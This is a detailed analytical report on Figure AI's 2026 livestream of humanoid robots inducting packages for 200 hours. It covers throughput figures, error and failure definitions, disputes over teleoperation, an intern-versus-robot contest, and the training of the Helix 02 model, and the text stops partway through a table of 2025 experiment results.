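# Figure's 24-hour package-sorting demonstration and the 2026 competition to sell humanoid robots

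## Humanoid robots, Figure AI and the job of feeding packages to a sorter

On 13 May 2026 Figure AI, a robotics company in California, began a livestream of its humanoid robots picking up packages, turning them over and setting them down on a conveyor belt. Figure had planned an eight-hour shift. The robots took turns working for 200 hours and handled 249,560 packages by the company's count, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. The stream drew millions of views and prompted an argument about whether such machines are ready for paid work in warehouses and factories.

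### The human shape, for and against

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is intended for places designed for people. Figure 03, the model in the livestream, stands about 1.7 metres tall and weighs about 60 kilograms. The definition of a humanoid is not fully settled. The Robot Report wrote that members of a working group preparing for humanoid standards argued at length over definitions when they tried to classify the machines. The international standards body, ISO, avoids the question in its draft safety standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The draft covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, whether it moves on legs or wheels and however many arms it has.

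The commercial argument for humanoid robots is that workplaces are already built for people. Aisles, stairs, shelves, carts and workbenches fit an adult body, and conventional automation usually means altering them to suit a machine. A humanoid could in principle take a worker's place without those changes, then move to another spot the next month. The buyer would pay for the hardware once and add jobs through software, while the maker could produce one design in large numbers. Zou, Parikh and Segal (2025), in *Figure*, a long profile of the company, quote Elon Musk of Tesla as saying that "Earth is already tailor-made for generalized humanoid robots." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told them he expects more training data for humanoids than for robots of any other shape, because a robot with a human physique can learn from records of human movement.

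Figure makes a stronger claim about sequencing, a job its robots have begun doing at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot picks unsorted car parts and places them in a cart in the order the assembly line needs. The parts shift and rotate in their bins, and the robot must also pull the loaded cart down the line. Figure says in *F.03 Arrives at BMW* that neither fixed automation nor a six-axis arm (the standard industrial robot arm, normally bolted to the floor) can do this work. That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't include an obvious competitor, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base.

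The opposing argument is that factories and warehouses mostly buy a machine to do one job, which often stays the same for years. A machine built for that job is usually faster and cheaper, and has fewer joints to wear out. Dulianinov (2026) makes this argument in *Humanoid robots won't be the future* and expects purpose-built robots to win in factories. Amazon was undecided in 2024. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company saw promise in the humanoid form but also wanted to test other types, perhaps with wheels instead of legs.

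Brad Porter, a former head of robotics at Amazon, raised a different objection in the same article. He said that developers lack the data to train a robot to work safely by itself in many settings, because nobody has spent twenty years uploading robot movements the way people uploaded text. Porter and Huang could both be right, since humanoids may have more usable data than other robots and still not have enough. Figure has since sought more data. *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company's collection platform had gathered 37.5 million videos by November 2026, though that count does not measure how much the videos improve a robot's work.

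A two-legged robot may fall over, possibly onto a person, when someone cuts its power, while a robot on a wide wheeled base can stop safely. Robots that balance therefore need separate safety rules. Until those rules and the robots mature, makers keep people away from the machines. Agility Robotics has so far run its deployed Digit robots, which have two legs and carry bins in warehouses, inside safeguarded workcells, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Such barriers weaken the case for the human form because the customer still has to rearrange the building.

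Makers also disagree about how human the robots' shape should be. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that "we've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person", according to ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026). Digit had birdlike legs and grippers for hands at the time. Yet Agility gave its next model, Digit 5, more human-like legs because they should help it lift heavy things from low down. Since Agility made the change to suit the job, it is some evidence for the human form, though only for the legs. Black (2026) argues in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that the future of humanoid robots depends on lower cost and better dexterity.

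### Where package induction fits

The job in the livestream is known in the trade as package induction, which means feeding parcels one at a time, label correctly turned, onto a belt that leads to a scanner and a sorter. The packages reach the induction point as a mixed stream, whether they come off trailers in bulk at a parcel carrier's hub or from the packing stations in a retailer's warehouse. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, Figure's account of the task from early 2025, describes rigid boxes and soft bags of many sizes and weights, which the robot must transfer from one moving conveyor to another. The worker or robot has to separate one package from the rest, find the label, turn the package until the label faces the scanner, and put it down clear of the others.

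The label should face the scanner. In Figure's set-up the scanner was underneath, as Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* explains, so the robots laid each box barcode down. They also pressed on plastic-wrapped packages so that the code would scan. If a scanner reads only one side and the label faces another way, the package has to go round again or wait for a person. Some sites scan several sides at once, so turning the package matters less there.

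After a good scan, software looks up the destination and the sorter pushes the package into the chute for its route. People or machines then load it into a bag, a cage or a truck. So the sorting itself happens after the robot has let go, although Figure and most of the press coverage use "sorting" for the robot's step. There is considerable other work around that step, such as unloading trailers, clearing jams, and dealing with torn labels, leaking boxes and items too big for the belt. The roboticist Ayanna Howard made this point about the livestream, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She said the robot was doing one small part of package sorting, without the range of perception, handling and exceptions that an actual logistics centre involves.

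Speed is usually measured in seconds per package, the elapsed time divided by the number of packages handled. Figure says a person takes about three seconds per package, or about 1,200 packages an hour.

Induction is an odd way to showcase a humanoid robot, because the belt brings packages to the robot while it stands in one place. It uses its hands, arms and cameras, but its legs matter mainly when it walks off to recharge. A fixed arm with a camera could attempt the same job. The task is a fair test of dexterity and endurance, but justifying a human-shaped machine requires evidence that the same robot can also do other work.

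### Figure and its rivals

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022 with $100 million of his own money, according to Zou and colleagues. He had co-founded Vettery, an online hiring marketplace that the staffing group Adecco bought in 2018, and Archer Aviation, which develops electric aircraft that take off vertically. Figure hired engineers from Boston Dynamics, Agility, Tesla and other technology companies. It started in Sunnyvale and now has its headquarters in nearby San Jose, where it staged the May 2026 run.

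Figure planned from the start to sell to businesses before households, reasoning that a warehouse is more orderly than a home. Its first robot was Figure 01, followed by Figure 02 in August 2024 and then Figure 03, which runs on a neural-network system called Helix 02. In November 2026 Adcock told employees that the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 and finished designing Figure 04, Koetsier reports.

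Among Figure's American competitors, Agility has gone furthest in warehouses, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 5 November 2026. Apptronik, a Texas company, makes a humanoid called Apollo for factory and warehouse work. Tesla is developing Optimus, which Musk has pitched as the company's future. Boston Dynamics, an affiliate of the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, makes Atlas and recently showed it carrying a 23-kilogram refrigerator, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours*.

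The investor Zhu Xiaohu counts more than 200 humanoid robot companies in China. The best known, Unitree, shipped over 5,500 two-legged humanoids in 2025 and listed in Shanghai in August 2026, according to *不想打工”的人形机器人，在仓库里吃灰* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. AgiBot and UBTech are other large Chinese makers. Shipments are a poor measure of factory work. They quadrupled worldwide in 2026, but most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

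### Who is doing the work: teleoperation and interventions

Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance, and companies use it for two different purposes. One is training, in which an operator guides the robot through a task many times and engineers use the recordings to train a policy, the network that chooses the robot's next movement from what it senses. Figure and Agility both do this. A robot trained this way can later work with nobody controlling it, so the use of teleoperation in training doesn't make it less autonomous.

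The other use is to run a demonstration, with an operator off camera steering some or all of what the audience sees. On video, this can look identical to autonomous operation. Figure said its robots ran fully autonomously in May, but TechRadar reported that some viewers did not believe it. A longer video does little to settle such a dispute. Control logs would help, as would an outside observer with access to the robots and the network. While the stream was still running, Ticong (2026) cautioned in *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* that the demonstration came from Figure and had not been independently audited.

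A robot can be fully autonomous and still need a lot of help. An intervention is any time a person has to assist, reset or replace a robot so that work can continue. Asia Business Daily reported that some robots in the livestream paused at stacked or misaligned boxes, and that some seemed to freeze and resumed only after a reset. A reset counts as an intervention only if a person did it, rather than the robot's own software.

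The economics depend heavily on how often a robot needs human help. A robot that handles 1,200 packages an hour and needs a person for one in every thousand will need help about every 50 minutes. With twenty such robots, someone will have to step in about every two and a half minutes, which is close to a full-time job. Average speed reflects these interruptions only if the clock keeps running while a person fixes the problem. In its 2025 tests, Figure did count time spent on resets against the robot's throughput.

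### Demonstration, pilot, deployment

In a demonstration, the maker chooses the task, the place and the packages. A pilot is a trial at a customer's site, usually with an end date and often with the maker's engineers nearby. A commercial deployment is continuing, paid work at a customer's site. Agility ran a pilot with the logistics company GXO in late 2023, then moved to a commercial deployment under a multi-year agreement in June 2024. GXO rents the robots for a recurring fee that covers software and maintenance, an arrangement called robots-as-a-service.

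Companies use "deployment" and "pilot" loosely. Figure and a BMW press release issued by Torka both call Figure 02's work at Spartanburg in 2025 a "deployment", but Ulrich Wieland, BMW's vice president for production control and logistics at the plant, called it a "pilot" in a statement that The Robot Report quoted. Other arrangements fall in between. Three unnamed manufacturers are paying Agility for programmes to develop applications, which is more than a free trial but less than routine use. Who pays, for how long, and what happens when the robot stops are safer guides than the label.

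### What each kind of evidence can show

A long unedited stream can show that the hardware lasts, that the robots recover from some of their mistakes, and roughly how fast they work, but it cannot show what the work costs or how the robots would handle packages that Figure did not choose.

A company's own tests can reveal more because engineers can change one thing at a time and measure the effect. Figure did this when it compared robots with and without stereo vision. The weakness of such tests is that the company chooses the conditions, the measure and which results to publish.

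Work at a customer's site is harder to stage than a demonstration, because the robot's maker doesn't control how parts arrive, the line has a schedule, and a customer whose production suffers has reason to complain. But both companies usually want to report good news, and figures such as "hours of operation" or "totes moved" mean little without the number of human interventions.

Contracts also show the judgement of buyers with money at stake, but an order may depend on the robot meeting specifications it has not yet met. Agility's more than $300 million in committed orders for Digit 5 carry conditions of this kind. A company can also have several customers and little revenue. Agility reported nine customer sites in September 2026, after a year in which its revenue was $1.8 million, according to its filing (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

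Roboticists and warehouse operators are probably most useful when they explain what a demonstration left out. Their forecasts deserve less weight, and some of these experts sell or have bought competing equipment.

Share prices are the least direct evidence. They reflect investors' guesses about sales years away and the general mood about technology shares. Within about a month of its listing, Unitree's market value had fallen more than 55% from its opening-day peak, but its robots are unlikely to have become half as useful in that time.

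## What the 200-hour livestream showed

### From eight hours to 200

Figure began the livestream after Scott Walter, a veteran of industrial automation, challenged it to keep its robots working for eight hours, according to an Interesting Engineering article quoted by Human Progress. On 13 May 2026 Adcock invited people on X to watch the robots "running a full 8-hr shift at human performance levels", as quoted in The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026). He warned that something would probably break. The stream was up by 11 a.m. in California, when Alan Timm, a robotics hobbyist, sent the link to his club's mailing list. Messerschmidt (2026), in *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, forwarded Timm's notes to a second club the next day. The resulting thread is useful because its members wrote down what they saw on screen, while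 most press coverage relied on Figure's announcements.

On 14 May, after the robots had passed 24 hours, Adcock wrote that "after zero failures yesterday, we decided to keep going" and called the run "uncharted territory", in posts that Glitchwire (2026) reproduced. Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating* instead attributes the extension to the unexpectedly large audience. Both probably played a part. Humanoid.guide reported that the stream drew more than 1.5 million views in its first eight hours and had passed 3 million by the 24-hour mark, and Figure, which was looking for customers and investors, would have had reason to keep it running.

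At roughly 72 hours, Figure planned to keep streaming until a robot physically broke down, according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours*. On Sunday 17 May, the company had an intern compete against the robots for ten hours. When Notebookcheck checked on 21 May, the stream was still running, with a robot tagged "Frank" at the belt and a little over 1,000 people watching. Figure ended the run that evening at 200 hours, with 249,560 packages on its counter. Adcock said no robot had failed. The run therefore ended without the breakdown Figure had said it was waiting for, and did not show how much longer the robots could have continued.

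### The belt and the relay of robots

*I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages* (Pain, 2026) gives the fullest description of the work. Packages came down a chute on the robot's left. The robot picked one up, turned it until the label faced down, and pushed it onto a conveyor belt on its right. It leaned forward for packages slightly out of reach, and its head swayed as it followed them with its cameras. It turned cardboard boxes over by pivoting them between its fingers, which Pain compared to a magic trick. The packages were small, a mix of cardboard boxes and soft shipping bags. Figure did not publish the proportion of each or the packages' weights.

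The conveyor was apparently a large loop that carried the same packages back to the chute. The investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider this, according to Humanoid.guide, and Timm had guessed it on the first afternoon. If so, 249,560 is the number of times a robot put a package on the belt, and the number of different packages was far smaller. Coors-Blankenship saw the exercise as a test of reliability, not a realistic measure of throughput at a busy warehouse. A loop is a reasonable way to test reliability because it doesn't require a quarter of a million parcels, but it also makes mistakes matter less. A package placed with its label facing the wrong way comes round again, whereas at a real hub it means extra work.

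One robot worked at a time while two others stood on chargers behind it. When its battery ran low, the working robot signalled for another to take over and walked to a wireless charger. Adcock said the system ran on four-hour battery cycles, according to The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg article. Notebookcheck, citing Figure, puts the battery life at about five hours under peak load.

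Yet people who watched saw much shorter stints. Timm reported on the first day that the robots changed places every hour, and suspected they needed to cool down as well as recharge. During the contest on 17 May, the first change came after about an hour and the next more than three hours later, according to ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026). Figure may have lengthened the stints as it gained confidence, or swapped robots for reasons other than charge. It never published the number of stints over the whole run, which would be about 50 if each lasted four hours and about 200 if each lasted one.

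The relay matters to buyers because it requires more than one robot per station. Timm concluded that continuous work at one place on the belt took three robots. Two might be enough with faster charging or longer stints, but one would not. Marco Walther pointed out in the same thread that Figure could instead fix pairs of arms on both sides of the belt and mount cameras overhead, since the station is permanent. The arms would need no batteries or relay, and he thought they would handle almost twice as many packages.

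The number of robots that took part is also unclear. Viewers named the first three Bob, Frank and Gary, and Figure put name tags on them. *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) reports that a fourth, Rose, joined later. heise describes a team of three named Bob, Jim and Rose. Together the reports give five names, so at least five robots worked during the 200 hours, unless Figure moved tags from one robot to another. The Machine Herald lists the size of the fleet as undisclosed.

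### The counts and the speed

News outlets reported the package count at many points during the run. All of the counts came from Figure, through its posts, Adcock's interviews or the counter on the stream. The speeds in the last column are calculated from those counts.

| Hours elapsed | Packages | Reported by | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 17 | over 22,000 | Ticong | about 2.8 |
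| 24 | over 28,000 | Jungco | about 3.1 |
| 24 | over 30,000 | Humanoid.guide | about 2.9 |
| about 26 | 33,137 | The Machine Herald | 2.8 |
| 30 | over 38,000 | Jungco | about 2.8 |
| 38 | nearly 50,000 | The Machine Herald | about 2.7 |
| about 50 | close to 60,000 | The Star | about 3.0 |
| about 72 | 88,000 | OODA Loop | about 2.9 |
| 81 | 101,391 | The Machine Herald | 2.9 |
| 200 | 249,560 | heise | 2.9 |

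The two counts for the 24-hour mark can't both be close to the true number. If the robots had handled only 28,000 packages by then, they would have had to handle one every 1.4 seconds to reach 33,137 two hours later, about twice as fast as they worked at any other time. At their usual pace they would have passed 28,000 after about 22 hours, so Figure's "more than 28,000" was probably a slightly outdated count that outlets attached to the 24-hour milestone. The higher count fits the rest of the series. Adcock's "close to 60,000" at 50 hours also looks low, by perhaps 3,000 packages, but he was speaking in round numbers in a television interview.

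With those two set aside, the speed hardly changes. The robots averaged 2.88 seconds per package over the first 81 hours and 2.89 over the remaining 119, when they handled 148,169 more packages. Overheating motors, worn fingers or an accumulation of small software errors would probably have made the second average noticeably worse. This steadiness is the best result of the run, and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines failure, though it does depend on Figure's counter. Nobody outside the company checked the total. Any viewer could count packages for a few minutes and compare, and Timm's impression was that the counter missed some.

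The averages cover all the time at the belt, including when robots changed places, hesitated or reset themselves, so the robots must have taken somewhat less than 2.9 seconds per package between those interruptions. Over the full 200 hours, they handled about 1,250 packages an hour.

Whether that counts as "human performance" depends on which people the robots are compared with. Figure's benchmark is three seconds per package. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* noted that some commenters on the stream doubted the robots were anywhere near human speed. The Machine Herald cites The Star for an average of about three seconds among human sorters, but The Star was reporting Adcock's own comparison, so it doesn't independently confirm Figure's benchmark.

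### What "without a failure" meant

Adcock used the phrase "zero failures" from the second day onward without defining it. In later coverage, heise describes 200 hours without a hardware problem, and the article that Human Progress quotes says there was not "a single hardware failure". The plan to stream until a robot physically broke down fits this narrower meaning. In this sense, only a robot breaking counted as a failure, so the term excluded packages on the floor, labels facing the wrong way, and robots that stood still for half a minute and then carried on.

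The robots made several kinds of mistakes during the livestream. heise reports that they dropped some packages and put others down badly. According to Humanoid.guide, Ayanna Howard noticed barcodes facing the wrong way and one package that a robot knocked off the conveyor. On a hobbyists' mailing list, Timm thought the robots were almost perfect with soft packages but often left box labels facing sideways, and he saw a soft package fall off the belt. Thomas Messerschmidt also saw several boxes go by with the label in the wrong direction. Karim Virani disagreed. The robots seemed very accurate to him, and he saw only one error, on a bag, in five minutes of watching.

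According to Pain, the robot often misjudged depth and closed its hand about an inch short of the package. After five or six misses in a row, it reset by raising its arms to chest height, repositioning its feet, and pausing before starting again. When the packages in front of it were arranged unusually, it went back and forth between them until something moved or it reset.

Figure explains these pauses, according to Fox News, by saying that Helix 02 can trigger a reset by itself when a robot gets stuck or meets a situation outside its expected behaviour, and the robot then resumes work. Figure also says that a robot with a software or hardware fault can leave the floor for maintenance while another takes over. The automatic reset is a real strength, but the replacement feature makes "without a failure" harder to interpret. A robot could develop a fault, walk away and be replaced, and the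 stream would look the same as when a robot leaves to charge. Adcock's statement implies that no robot was replaced because of broken hardware. It is unknown whether any was replaced because of a software fault, and the five name tags leave some room for doubt.

Figure has not published an error rate, so the only estimates come from viewers. Pain estimated that the robot flung about one package in a hundred off the side of the belt. Virani counted one error in five minutes, during which the robots handled roughly 100 packages, so his rate is also about one in a hundred, although his error was of a different kind. Neither number is reliable. But if Pain was about right, a package left the belt every five minutes or so, and around 2,500 did during the whole run. Somebody must have been picking them up, or the loop would gradually have run out of packages. BigGo Finance gave a "breakage rate"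 of 0.3%, which The Machine Herald could not find anywhere else. It is unclear whether "breakage" means damaged packages or dropped ones.

Wrong-way labels were probably more common than dropped packages. Adcock told Bloomberg that Figure aimed to reach 90% success when packages flip for barcode scanning, The Star reported. Companies don't usually set goals they have already met, so the success rate in May was presumably below 90%. It is unclear whether he meant all packages or only the ones the robot has to turn over. If he meant all of them, then even at the target rate about 125 packages an hour, or one every half minute, would reach the scanner with the label out of sight. That would matter a good deal at a site with a single scanner underneath, but little at one that scans several sides.

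The hardware claim is more solid, but 200 hours is a short time in the life of a warehouse machine. If failures occur at a constant average rate and none occurs in 200 hours, we can be 95% confident only that the average time between failures is longer than about a third of that, or 67 hours. At that lower limit, a warehouse with twenty such stations running day and night would have a robot break down every three or four hours on average. The true average time between failures may be much longer. Letting the stream run until something broke, as Figure had planned, would have narrowed the range considerably.

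Figure was also slightly inconsistent about stoppages. According to Jungco, it wrote on X at 30 hours that there had been no downtime. A day later, Adcock told Bloomberg that there had been almost none. The difference is small, but a buyer would want to know how many minutes the robots were down, how many resets there were, how long each one took, and how often a person stepped in. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* similarly complained that the interview gave no failure rates and no details of how the robots recovered from jams or awkwardly placed packages.

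### Teleoperation and help off camera

The argument about remote control started with a few gestures. In one clip a robot appeared to touch its head, and people who already suspected a hidden operator thought the operator was adjusting a virtual-reality headset, which is often used to steer humanoid robots. TechRadar's reporter was not persuaded, and added that Figure had no reason to lie. But Figure uses its robots' autonomy to attract investors and customers, so it did have a motive, whether or not it acted on it.

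Adcock answered the suspicion on Bloomberg Television on 15 May. "There's absolutely no teleoperation into this," he said. He said viewers would see a robot move its left hand up and out of the way every time it turned left to fetch packages. It was a good answer because anyone could check it against the stream. Pain, who was not writing about the dispute, described the same movement five days later and explained that the arm would otherwise hit a metal wall beside the chute. One would expect a trained policy to repeat a movement with a practical purpose at every turn.

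Even a pointless gesture would not prove that a person was controlling the robot. Figure trains its robots partly on recordings of people steering them. If an operator reaches up to adjust a headset while recording, that movement stays in the data, and a policy trained on it might reproduce the gesture. This is only a guess about the clip, but the possibility makes a human-looking gesture poor evidence either way.

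The robots' mistakes are better evidence that they were working on their own. A person who closes the hand an inch short of a package will normally reach further on the second or third try. The robot that Pain watched missed the same way five or six times before it reset. It also got stuck between packages, in a way that would be odd for an operator who could see the chute clearly. Someone could have faked these mistakes, but that would be strange in a demonstration meant to impress customers.

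On the first day, Timm raised the suspicion that the video was not live, writing that in Figure's place he would have recorded it beforehand to avoid surprises. He partly withdrew the remark the next morning, when the robots were still working and had name tags on. Viewers had invented the names after the stream began, so at least the footage showing the tags cannot date from before 13 May.

Occasional remote help is harder to rule out. An operator might take over for a few seconds when a robot gets stuck, and on video the robot would appear to recover by itself. Adcock said that Helix 02 ran entirely on the robots' own computers with no remote human involvement, but video cannot show where a robot's commands come from. The presence of a wireless link would not prove remote help either, since the robots have to signal each other when one needs replacing. On balance, the public evidence favours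 Adcock's account but cannot confirm it.

The robots may also have had physical help. Pain thought a person just out of view was using what looked like a broom handle to nudge packages down the chute when the robot got stuck. He was not certain, and nobody else seems to have reported it. If he was right, the robots could still have been fully autonomous and Adcock's denial of teleoperation could still be true, but the broader claim that the robots worked without intervention would be false. The nudges would also make the average speed look better than the robots could manage alone, because each one would shorten a pause that might otherwise have lasted until the next reset. A second camera covering the whole chute would have shown whether this happened, at almost no cost.

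### The contest with an intern

On 17 May, with the stream in its fifth day, Adcock wrote on X, "We got bored. Time for Man vs. Machine." Aimé Gérard, an intern at Figure, did the same job as the robots for ten hours while people bet on the result. Gérard won by 192 packages, handling 12,924 to the robots' 12,732. Adcock gave the average times as 2.79 seconds per package for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots.

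Adcock's figure for Gérard, 2.79 seconds, is the full ten hours (36,000 seconds) divided by 12,924, so it includes his lunch break. The robots had no comparable break, because one took over when another left. The two numbers, which differ by four hundredths of a second, are therefore not quite a comparison of working speeds, though most of the coverage treated them as one.

Gérard had meal and rest breaks under California labour law, according to BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI’s Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest*. The reports don't say how long he was away, but the California Department of Industrial Relations requires a paid ten-minute rest for every four hours of work, or the greater part of four hours, and a meal break of at least 30 minutes for anyone who works more than five hours. A second meal break is due only when the day goes beyond ten hours. *California Meal and Rest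 Period Rules Are Absurd*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that an employee who works ten hours gets two rest periods and one meal break, which add up to at least 50 minutes.

If Gérard took exactly those 50 minutes of breaks, he handled his 12,924 packages in 33,000 seconds of work, averaging 2.55 seconds each, compared with 2.83 for the robots. He was therefore about 11% faster while at the belt, handling roughly 1,410 packages an hour to their 1,273. Changing the assumed break time affects this result only slightly. He would have averaged 2.65 seconds per package with only a half-hour lunch and 2.51 with a full hour of breaks.

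The course of the contest fits this reading. BeInCrypto reports that the robots went ahead around the fifth hour, when Gérard took a bathroom break, and Digital Today says they led only briefly, until he returned and overtook them. By the fifth hour he would normally have had his lunch and one of his rests. At the working paces above, 40 minutes away from the belt would have put him about 250 packages behind at the halfway point, and he would have recovered in the second half to finish 192 ahead. ForkLog reports that he tired and slowed down, so he must have started faster than the pace assumed here.

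One person's result is weak evidence about people in general, and Gérard's could understate or overstate what a typical worker can do. He was an intern, and an experienced parcel handler would probably waste fewer movements and might well be faster. But he was also racing for only one day, in front of a large audience. Digital Today reported that his fingers were blistered, his left arm and lower back hurt, and he said another half-hour would have made him quit. No warehouse could expect that pace from the same person five days a week. A fair comparison would need several trained workers over ordinary shifts.

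The comparison is further complicated because Gérard worked alone while the robots took turns. That setup is sensible for comparing two ways of staffing a place on the belt, but a warehouse can also have another worker cover lunch. At Gérard's working pace, people taking turns would have handled about 14,100 packages in the ten hours, about 1,370 more than the robots. A single robot, with a battery that lasts four or five hours, would have had to leave the belt to charge and would have lost by much more than 192 packages.

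No one published an accuracy score for either side, which may be the most serious gap in the results. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* noted that the results covered throughput but not error rates or how often anyone had to intervene. Both a person and a robot can sort faster by being careless about labels. If, for illustration, Gérard had placed 99% of his packages correctly and the robots 90%, the rate Figure was aiming for, his lead in correctly placed packages would be over 1,300 instead of 192. If he was less accurate than the robots, they may have placed more packages correctly than he did.

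Adcock said of the result that "this is the last time a human will ever win". That was not a very bold forecast for a rematch under the same rules, since the robots needed to handle only 1.5% more packages to draw level, and viewers had already noticed how much faster they were than in an earlier demonstration. To beat Gérard's pace while he was working, they would need to cut about a tenth from their time per package without putting more labels the wrong way up. BeInCrypto and Digital Today both pointed out that robots can keep going after a person's shift ends, so a lead over ten hours might not last a week. That applies to one exhausted intern, but a parcel hub that runs around the clock already replaces its workers at the end of each shift, so the comparison there depends on the pace, accuracy and cost of people and robots at the belt.

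## How the robot was trained and what Figure's own tests measured

A neural network produced the movements that viewers watched in May, after learning from recordings of people steering a robot through the same job. Figure has described the network and published several experiments on it, which help explain the livestream's pace and some of the mistakes. The package experiments date from 2025, when the robots were slower, but their results include how often the label ended up facing the scanner, a measurement missing from the livestream.

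### One package through Helix 02

Helix 02 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes three networks running at different speeds. When a package comes down the chute, one of them, System 2, interprets the scene and sets the goal. It passes the goal on as a list of numbers, called a latent vector, instead of a sentence. According to Figure's *Helix* (February 2025), System 2 in the first version had seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had already been trained on text and pictures from the internet, and updated the latent vector seven to nine times a second.

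System 1 turns the goal into movement. It takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips, and the positions of the joints, and computes a target for every joint in the body 200 times a second. The palm cameras are useful when the package blocks the view from the head.

System 0 then follows those targets while keeping the robot upright. When the robot leans forward for a package, its weight shifts, and the hips, knees and ankles have to compensate. System 0 sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. It is a small network, with 10 million parameters, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, converted to fit the robot's joints. The training took place entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. Figure trained the network to reproduce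 the human movements without the robot falling over, and varied the simulated conditions at random so that the network would also work on real robots.

At the livestream's average of 2.9 seconds per package, System 1 would have set new joint targets about 580 times for each package, and System 0 would have sent about 2,900 rounds of motor commands. System 2 probably had little to do, because the goal was the same for every package. All the improvements Figure reported for the package task in 2025 were to System 1.

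Figure split the work between two networks because a large network can recognise unfamiliar objects and follow instructions but is too slow to guide a hand, while a small one is fast but less general. It trained the first Helix's two networks together, so that errors in movement led to corrections in both. That version ran entirely on two graphics processors inside the robot, which is consistent with Adcock's statement that the May robots relied only on their own computers but doesn't prove it.

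### Learning from people at the controls

Each teleoperated recording pairs the robot's sensor readings with what the operator made it do. Training adjusts the network until its movements come close to the operator's in the same situation, a method called imitation learning. The first Helix learned from about 500 hours of such recordings, covering many kinds of household objects. For the package task in February 2025, Figure found that eight hours of carefully chosen recordings were enough to produce a working policy.

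A network trained this way copies bad habits as readily as good ones, so Figure's engineers removed recordings in which the operator was slow, missed the package or failed. They kept recordings in which a package slipped by chance and the operator corrected for it, presumably because the network needs examples of what to do after a slip. If the operator had caused the problem, they removed the recording. They also worked with the operators to make their techniques more alike.

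The policy trained on these curated recordings had 40% better throughput than one trained on uncurated recordings, with a third less data. Part of the gain is almost automatic, since a network trained without slow demonstrations has no slow movements to copy. Consistency probably helped too. Training penalises the network for the distance between its movement and the operator's, so if half the operators turn a box left and half turn it right, the movement with the lowest penalty may be one in between that hardly turns the box at all. Figure's comparison does not separate the effect of speed from that of consistency.

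Figure measured throughput in these tests relative to the demonstrations, counting any time spent on resets. A score of 1.1 means the robot worked 10% faster than the people who gave the demonstrations. But those people were steering a robot and would presumably have been much quicker with their own hands, so a score above 1 isn't evidence that the robot could keep up with a warehouse worker.

The same policy also has to work on more than one robot, even though camera angles and joint responses vary slightly between machines. Figure trained another network to work out where a robot's hands are from its own camera images, so that each machine can calibrate itself while it runs. Figure then took a policy trained on one robot's data and ran it on several others, reporting "a comparable level" of performance but giving no numbers. The May relay is stronger evidence that one policy can work across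 robots, because several robots took turns and the average pace hardly changed, although Figure may have used data from many robots to train that policy.

### Playing the movements faster

System 1 produces movement in action chunks, which are short series of joint targets. The robot carries out some or all of each chunk before the next one takes over. This made it easy for Figure to speed up the robot without retraining it, using a method it named "Sport Mode".

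At 200 steps a second, a one-second chunk has 200 steps. Sport Mode replaces them with 160 steps spaced evenly along the same path, most of them between the original ones. The robot still plays 200 steps a second, so it finishes the movement in 0.8 seconds. If the hand travels 40 centimetres, it now averages 2.5 millimetres per step instead of 2. Figure calls this a 20% speed-up because the movement takes 20% less time, although the hand moves 25% faster.

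The method worked well up to a speed-up of 50%, at which point the robot was handling packages faster than its teachers had. Beyond that, throughput dropped substantially. Figure says the movements became too imprecise and the robot needed frequent resets.

Basic mechanics suggests why. To follow the same path in less time, the robot has to accelerate and brake harder. Its acceleration grows with the square of its speed, so it is 56% higher in the example above. If a 50% speed-up means half the time, as Figure's 20% example implies, it is four times as high. Higher acceleration makes the joints more likely to lag behind their targets. A soft bag also still flops over at its own rate and the conveyor keeps its usual speed, so a hand that moves much faster than in the demonstrations may arrive before the package does.

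Resets can cancel out the time saved by sorting faster. For example, a robot that takes four seconds per package and never needs a reset would outpace one that takes three seconds but loses 20 seconds to a reset after every 15 packages. The resets would add about 1.3 seconds per package, raising the second robot's average to 4.3 seconds.

### The 2025 experiments on data and sensing

In June 2025, Figure's *Scaling Helix* reported how the same network performed after training on about 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of recorded demonstrations. Figure measured the average time per package and how often the barcode ended up facing down towards the scanner. The table shows the results for 10 and 60 hours, and for a bigger network that Figure also trained on the 60-hour set. The last two columns are calculated from Figure's numbers.

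| Version | Seconds per package | Label success | Right way up per hour | Wrong way up per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of data | 6.84 | 88.2% | 464 | 62 |
| 60 hours of data | 4.31 | 94.4% | 788 | 47 |
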